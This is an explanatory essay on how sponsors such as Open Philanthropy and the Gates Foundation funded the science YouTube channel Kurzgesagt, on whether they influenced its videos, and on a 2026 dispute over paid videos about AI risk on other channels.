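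Viewers' comments are the most direct evidence that Kurzgesagt can affect people's lives. Young and colleagues analysed the 50 most-liked comments on a 2021 video about how the studio simplifies science. They found appreciation in 42 and an emotional or personal response in 29. Some commenters said the channel had influenced their education or choice of career. But fans' likes determined which comments were in the sample, and the studio made the video with a research project that included two of the three authors. The comments also concern the channel as a whole, not longtermism.

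The comments on "The Last Human" show the same problem. Many of the top ones were delighted, and one viewer liked the unfamiliar idea of living near the beginning of human history. Another viewer sorted the comments by date and found that a smaller share were this positive. But when "Is Civilization on the Brink of Collapse?", the video sponsored by MacAskill, had 1.2 million views on its first day, a commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum found that most of its top comments were critical. Some complained that both videos focused on hypothetical future people at the expense of those suffering now.

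## Did the funder influence the videos?

Kurzgesagt says that it alone decides what goes into its videos, whoever pays for them. In a statement on Reddit on 23 January 2023, the studio said that its own staff do all the research and that every deal it has signed rules out editorial influence from sponsors or donors. In a video about its finances that March, it said that sponsors may suggest a topic area, such as "global health" or "climate change", but cannot influence the details or the conclusions, according to the summary in Video Highlight's *How We Make Money on YouTube with 20M Subs*.

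Outsiders have only the studio's word for this, because neither side has published the contracts. The exception for topics is also large, since a newspaper editor would count the choice of subject as an editorial decision, and often as the most important one. A funder could request and get a video about humanity's far future without having any editorial influence as Kurzgesagt defines it.

Kurzgesagt and Open Philanthropy also emphasised different uses of the money. In January 2023, the studio said it was spending the March 2022 payment on translations and TikTok content. In March, it said that Open Philanthropy's money went only to specific projects, such as starting channels in new languages. The funder's description of the first contract begins with videos on effective altruism and the long-run future, and the studio names Open Philanthropy on its website as the sponsor of "The Last Human".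 The studio's descriptions are accurate but incomplete, as they barely indicate that the funder was also paying for videos on its own favourite subjects. The third contract came two months after the finances video and was only for such videos.

### How much of the studio's income came from Open Philanthropy?

In its January statement, Kurzgesagt said that 65 per cent of its income from 2020 to 2022 came from viewers, through its shop, the crowdfunding site Patreon and YouTube advertising, and 24 per cent came from sponsorships and grants. Its March video gave more detailed income figures, covering eight years.

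| Source of income | Share over eight years |
|---|---|
| Shop | 40% |
| YouTube advertising | 13% |
| Patreon | 9% |
| Open Philanthropy | 5% |
| Gates organisations | 3% |
| Other institutions, such as the Red Cross and the UN | 2% |
| Everything else | 28% |

The two sets of figures are compatible. Shop, advertising and Patreon add up to 62 per cent over eight years, close to the 65 per cent for the three most recent years. Institutions account for 10 per cent in the longer list and 24 per cent in the January statement, but the January figure also includes commercial sponsors.

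Open Philanthropy's share of Kurzgesagt's income was higher while it was paying than the eight-year average of 5 per cent suggests. The first contract dates from December 2021, so nearly all of the money must have arrived in roughly the last year of the period. If the studio had earned the same amount every year, that money would have been 40 per cent of one year's income. Kurzgesagt was growing, so the true share was probably lower. If the studio earned a quarter of its eight-year total in 2022, Open Philanthropy provided about 20 per cent of that year's income, and if it earned a third, about 15 per cent. Across 2020 to 2022, the share cannot have been above 24 per cent, the total for all sponsorships and grants.

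The Gates funding was smaller but lasted longer. Besides the $570,000 that the Gates Foundation committed in 2015, Bill Gates's blog, Gates Notes, sponsored a video on climate change. Kurzgesagt said the Gates organisations had funded a wide variety of topics, many of which the studio had suggested itself. It also reports a "generous grant" from the foundation in 2025 for "free & independently produced videos", but doesn't give the amount.

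### What did the critics say?

The YouTuber The Hated One made the sharpest accusation in December 2022, when he argued that billionaires had in effect bought Kurzgesagt. In his video's description, he called the channel "a major tool for propaganda of their billionaire sponsors". He estimated that it had received $7 million from billionaires' funds, twice the $3.5 million he thought it had ever received through Patreon.

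His figure of $7 million is close to the published amounts. The first two Open Philanthropy contracts and the 2015 Gates grant add up to between $6.2 and $6.4 million, and Gates Notes had also paid for at least one video. But he compared this only with Patreon income and left out the shop, which brought in more than four times as much. Kurzgesagt replied that most of its money comes from viewers and that its deals give sponsors no editorial say.

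The studio's percentages also seem to contradict his comparison, because they put Patreon at 9 per cent and Open Philanthropy and Gates together at 8. This is probably because he was counting money promised and the studio was counting money received. If his Patreon estimate was right, the studio earned about $39 million in eight years, and 5 per cent of that is $1.9 million, about a third of what the first two Open Philanthropy contracts were worth.

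Neither set of numbers shows that a sponsor changed a video. The Hated One's evidence about the videos' content mostly concerns Gates. In the first half of his source list, two entries are Open Philanthropy's contract pages, and most of the rest are about the Gates Foundation, poverty statistics and climate technology. He later added links above the description to the studio's statement and his own reply on Reddit, and left the word "propaganda" in place.

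The essayist Alex Mell-Taylor had made a more careful criticism a year earlier in *The Inescapable Neoliberal Bias Behind ‘Kurzgesagt — In a Nutshell’*. He praised the studio's research but argued that its videos favour markets and technology over political change. The essay came out on 23 December 2021, the month of the first Open Philanthropy contract, so the money cannot have shaped the videos he discusses.

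One of Mell-Taylor's examples is the climate video that Gates Notes sponsored. The narrator mentions the view that only a move away from capitalism will help, answers that no political system has yet become truly sustainable, and tells viewers to vote "at the ballot" and "with your wallet". Gates had a book out that recommended much the same mix of public research money and private investment. Another is a video on population in Africa, made with the 2015 grant, which presents Bangladesh's falling birth rate mainly as an economic gain. But Mell-Taylor finds the same outlook in a video on alien civilizations, without naming a sponsor for it. The narrator says that successful species are likely to be competitive and greedy for resources, which Mell-Taylor regards as modern capitalism projected onto the universe.

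Mell-Taylor doubted that the studio was conspiring with Gates. Mell-Taylor instead proposed a feedback loop in which wealthy funders reward creators who already share their outlook, which gives those creators a reason not to offend the funders.

Kurzgesagt had given a general answer to charges of bias in an earlier video, "Can You Trust Kurzgesagt Videos?". It said that it labels opinions as opinions, but presents a conclusion as fact when the evidence clearly supports it. This works for homeopathy, one of the studio's own examples, but less well for poverty or the moral importance of people who do not yet exist, where more evidence would not end the disagreement because much of it is about values.

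Some viewers saw "Is Civilization on the Brink of Collapse?" as publicity for Will MacAskill's book. This was reasonable, since the video came out alongside the book and recommended it, although the studio openly credited MacAskill as the sponsor. The case resembles the Gates climate video, whose sponsor also had a book with similar conclusions. It is evidence that Kurzgesagt made videos close to its sponsors' views, but not evidence of Open Philanthropy's influence, since the credit does not name Open Philanthropy.

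### How could a funder influence a video?

The critics tend to treat several kinds of influence as one. A funder can dictate what a video concludes, choose its subject, or pick creators who already agree. A creator can also avoid certain subjects or criticisms, without being told to, in order to keep the funding. Kurzgesagt's terms prevent funders from dictating a video's conclusions, but they don't rule out the other kinds of influence.

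#### Dictating conclusions

There is no public evidence that Open Philanthropy changed a script, and "The Last Human" gives some reason to doubt that it did. The video leaves AI out of its list of threats, even though Open Philanthropy was paying Rational Animations for videos about AI in the same years. A funder that controlled the script would probably have added AI.

Both videos that credit Open Philanthropy link to 80,000 Hours, a careers non-profit that Open Philanthropy also funded, which is some evidence of influence. Kurzgesagt may have chosen the links because they suited the subject, 80,000 Hours may have arranged them, or the contract may have required them. A contractual requirement would be hard to reconcile with the studio's claim that sponsors cannot influence details.

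A partner can also shape a video without any contractual power. Kurzgesagt made a 2015 video on addiction with the journalist Johann Hari, then removed it in 2019 and admitted that it had presented one argument as fact without considering other theories. The studio had relied too heavily on one persuasive source. It said it had since begun having experts check all its arguments. This should reduce the risk, although experts can check facts more easily than they can settle moral questions.

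#### Choosing topics

The evidence is much stronger here because Open Philanthropy's descriptions of the contracts name the topics. Other partners' videos follow the same pattern. The Red Cross worked with Kurzgesagt on a video about a nuclear attack on a city. According to Erasmus University Rotterdam's *TRESCA project collaborates with YouTube channel that’s lying to 17 million people*, the studio worked with TRESCA, a research project on trust in science, on a video released in December 2021 about how science communicators simplify and mislead.

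Paying for a topic is a form of influence even if the studio writes every word. A video on engineered viruses takes up weeks of work that could have gone into one on malaria or housing, and viewers may reasonably assume that the subjects they see most often are the most important. But the visible effect on the main channel was small, with two credited videos out of more than 350. The short clips could have had a larger effect.

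It is also unclear who proposed the subjects. The studio said it often suggested the topics that Gates paid for, and it may have done the same with Open Philanthropy. If so, the funder helped decide which of its own ideas the studio could afford to make.

#### Picking creators who already agree

Kurzgesagt and its critic Mell-Taylor have both practically said that funders support channels that already share their views. On its page for potential partners, Kurzgesagt says it loves to work with "like-minded people", and the narrator of "The Last Human" says that the funder's values align with the studio's in many ways. Mell-Taylor observes that Gates does not pay for Philosophy Tube, a channel far more critical of the rich.

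This is also the best explanation for why the funded videos sound like the studio's other work. Kurzgesagt describes its worldview as "science-based, humanist and optimistic" and says it thinks a utopian future is possible, but the page where it says this is undated. The studio also said in its finances video that it wanted to inspire long-term thinking, but that video came out after the first payments. The video on alien civilizations is better evidence because it was out by December 2021, when Mell-Taylor criticized it. It is about how far a civilization could expand, a topic that "The Last Human" later covered for humans. So the studio was interested in the far future before Open Philanthropy is known to have paid it.

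Kurzgesagt held its outlook before it received the money, so it did not change its views for a fee. The money may still have influenced the public. Even if a funder pays only people who sincerely agree with it already, viewers will hear more of that opinion than they otherwise would.

#### Avoiding offence

No contract can rule out self-censorship, because a studio can censor itself without being asked. Kurzgesagt had some reason to keep Open Philanthropy happy. The funder may have provided 15 to 20 per cent of Kurzgesagt's income in 2022, and the studio had launched six new channels partly because of that support. A third contract did follow. On the other hand, the shop and Patreon made Kurzgesagt unusually secure. Its German channel also left Funk, the public broadcasters' network, in January 2023, so the studio has given up an institutional backer before.

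Neither side has direct evidence. Failing to find a Kurzgesagt video that challenges longtermism or large private foundations would prove little, since most science channels have never made one either. Mell-Taylor concedes that the studio probably would not have promoted more radical solutions anyway.

### Does it matter that Kurzgesagt is an educational channel?

A physicist who blogs as 4gravitons argues that such funding is normal for educators. *Everybody Who Isn’t “Viewers Like You”* (2026) compares science YouTubers with American children's television, where government departments and foundations pay for programmes on subjects they want children to learn. Viewers accept this because the material is well established. Journalists face stricter standards because people rely on their judgement, so funders more often cover costs such as travel and leave the conclusion open.

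By this standard, "The Most Dangerous Weapon Is Not Nuclear" is mostly education when it explains the falling price of genome sequencing. "The Last Human" is a harder case. Its arithmetic is ordinary teaching, but its claim that the unborn are the most disenfranchised group is a disputed moral judgement. Presenting that claim requires the independence people expect of a journalist, and it is also the part of the video closest to the funder's beliefs.

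Both videos named Open Philanthropy in their credits, and the funder published pages on contracts that it could have kept private. Viewers who read the credits could take the connection into account, but the credits did not show how much the funder had paid or what it had asked for.

### The 2026 dispute over paid AI videos

Suspicion of sponsored science videos grew in September 2026, after the German physicist and YouTuber Sabine Hossenfelder said someone had offered her money to warn viewers that AI would kill them. According to Huxiu's *谁在给我们制造 AI 焦虑* (2026), an article on a Chinese business site, the offer came from a lobbying group that would not name its funders. The group had already written the script, including which papers she should cite and how frightened she should look. Hossenfelder refused the offer, and also said that other people pay creators to promote optimism about AI.

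4gravitons links the approach to effective altruists, some of whom fund videos about AI risk, but Huxiu reports that the offer left no money trail. Neither account mentions Open Philanthropy or its successor, Coefficient Giving. Because no group is named, nobody in particular can give the other side of the story. The nearest thing to a defence comes from 4gravitons, who thought the pitch would have been reasonable for an educator but was a mistake with Hossenfelder, whose audience comes for her independent verdicts. That defence works for a grant to teach a subject, but it is much less convincing when a secret sponsor supplies a finished script.

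Other deals were more open. ControlAI, a British non-profit that campaigns on the risk of extinction from AI, sponsored an episode of Hank Green's channel SciShow that drew 1.8 million views, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity* (2026). ControlAI's own channel had received just over 8,000 views in 2025 and 2026, which explains why it would rather pay an established channel. The Future of Life Institute, which also worries about AI, had funded 30 media projects. Petr Lebedev, who runs a small science channel, wrote in *AI safety YouTube channel* that he had received 35k from the institute and 120k from BlueDot, a training organisation, for three videos promoting its courses.

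In a statement quoted in The Philadelphia Inquirer, Green said that he wanted to show viewers a range of opinions, and that he leaned towards thinking it "silly to think AI would kill us". If that was his view, a sponsor concerned about extinction had paid a channel whose host largely disagreed with it, though the sponsorship still paid for attention to the subject.

ControlAI had a more direct role in a video by Rational Animations, which Open Philanthropy also funded. Andrea Miotti, the head of ControlAI, co-wrote the script, and his organisation gave extensive feedback on several drafts, according to Rational Animations' *What if AI just keeps getting smarter*. Kurzgesagt's terms, as the studio describes them, would forbid this.

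| Arrangement | Partner's known part in the script | Partner named? |
|---|---|---|
| Open Philanthropy and Kurzgesagt | None, according to the studio | Yes |
| ControlAI and SciShow | Not public | Yes |
| ControlAI and Rational Animations | Co-wrote it | Yes |
| BlueDot and Lebedev | Not public | Yes |
| Offer to Hossenfelder, refused | Wrote it in advance, by her account | No |

There is little evidence that Open Philanthropy's contracts paid Kurzgesagt for videos about AI. But one software developer made a video that grouped Kurzgesagt with SciShow and the science YouTuber Kyle Hill, and asked whether such channels were acting as a publicity arm of the AI industry.

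This accusation rests on the idea that talk of all-powerful AI helps the companies building it. A blogger at fromjason.xyz similarly argues that Green's videos repeat what AI executives tell Congress, and that the resulting regulation would give a few billionaires control of the technology. But political groups with money from the AI industry attack the same warnings as a threat to American progress. The two camps cannot both be right about whom the videos serve, and neither has produced evidence that an AI company paid for Kurzgesagt's videos.

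The industry's allies have also paid for content. Philip Dowdell reported in Model Republic's *Who paid right-wing influencers to promote Nvidia chip sales to China?* that more than 80 influencers on X had probably taken money to share largely pro-industry articles, mostly without disclosing it. Tyler Johnston collected over 10,000 posts for *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?* (2026) and found that accounts tied to the industry, its political groups and the White House did much to spread the claim that AI warnings are a paid campaign. Johnston also found that some of the loudest critics had no known industry ties, and accepts that groups warning about AI are well funded and deserve scepticism. Critics' motives have no bearing on whether a sponsor wrote a particular script.
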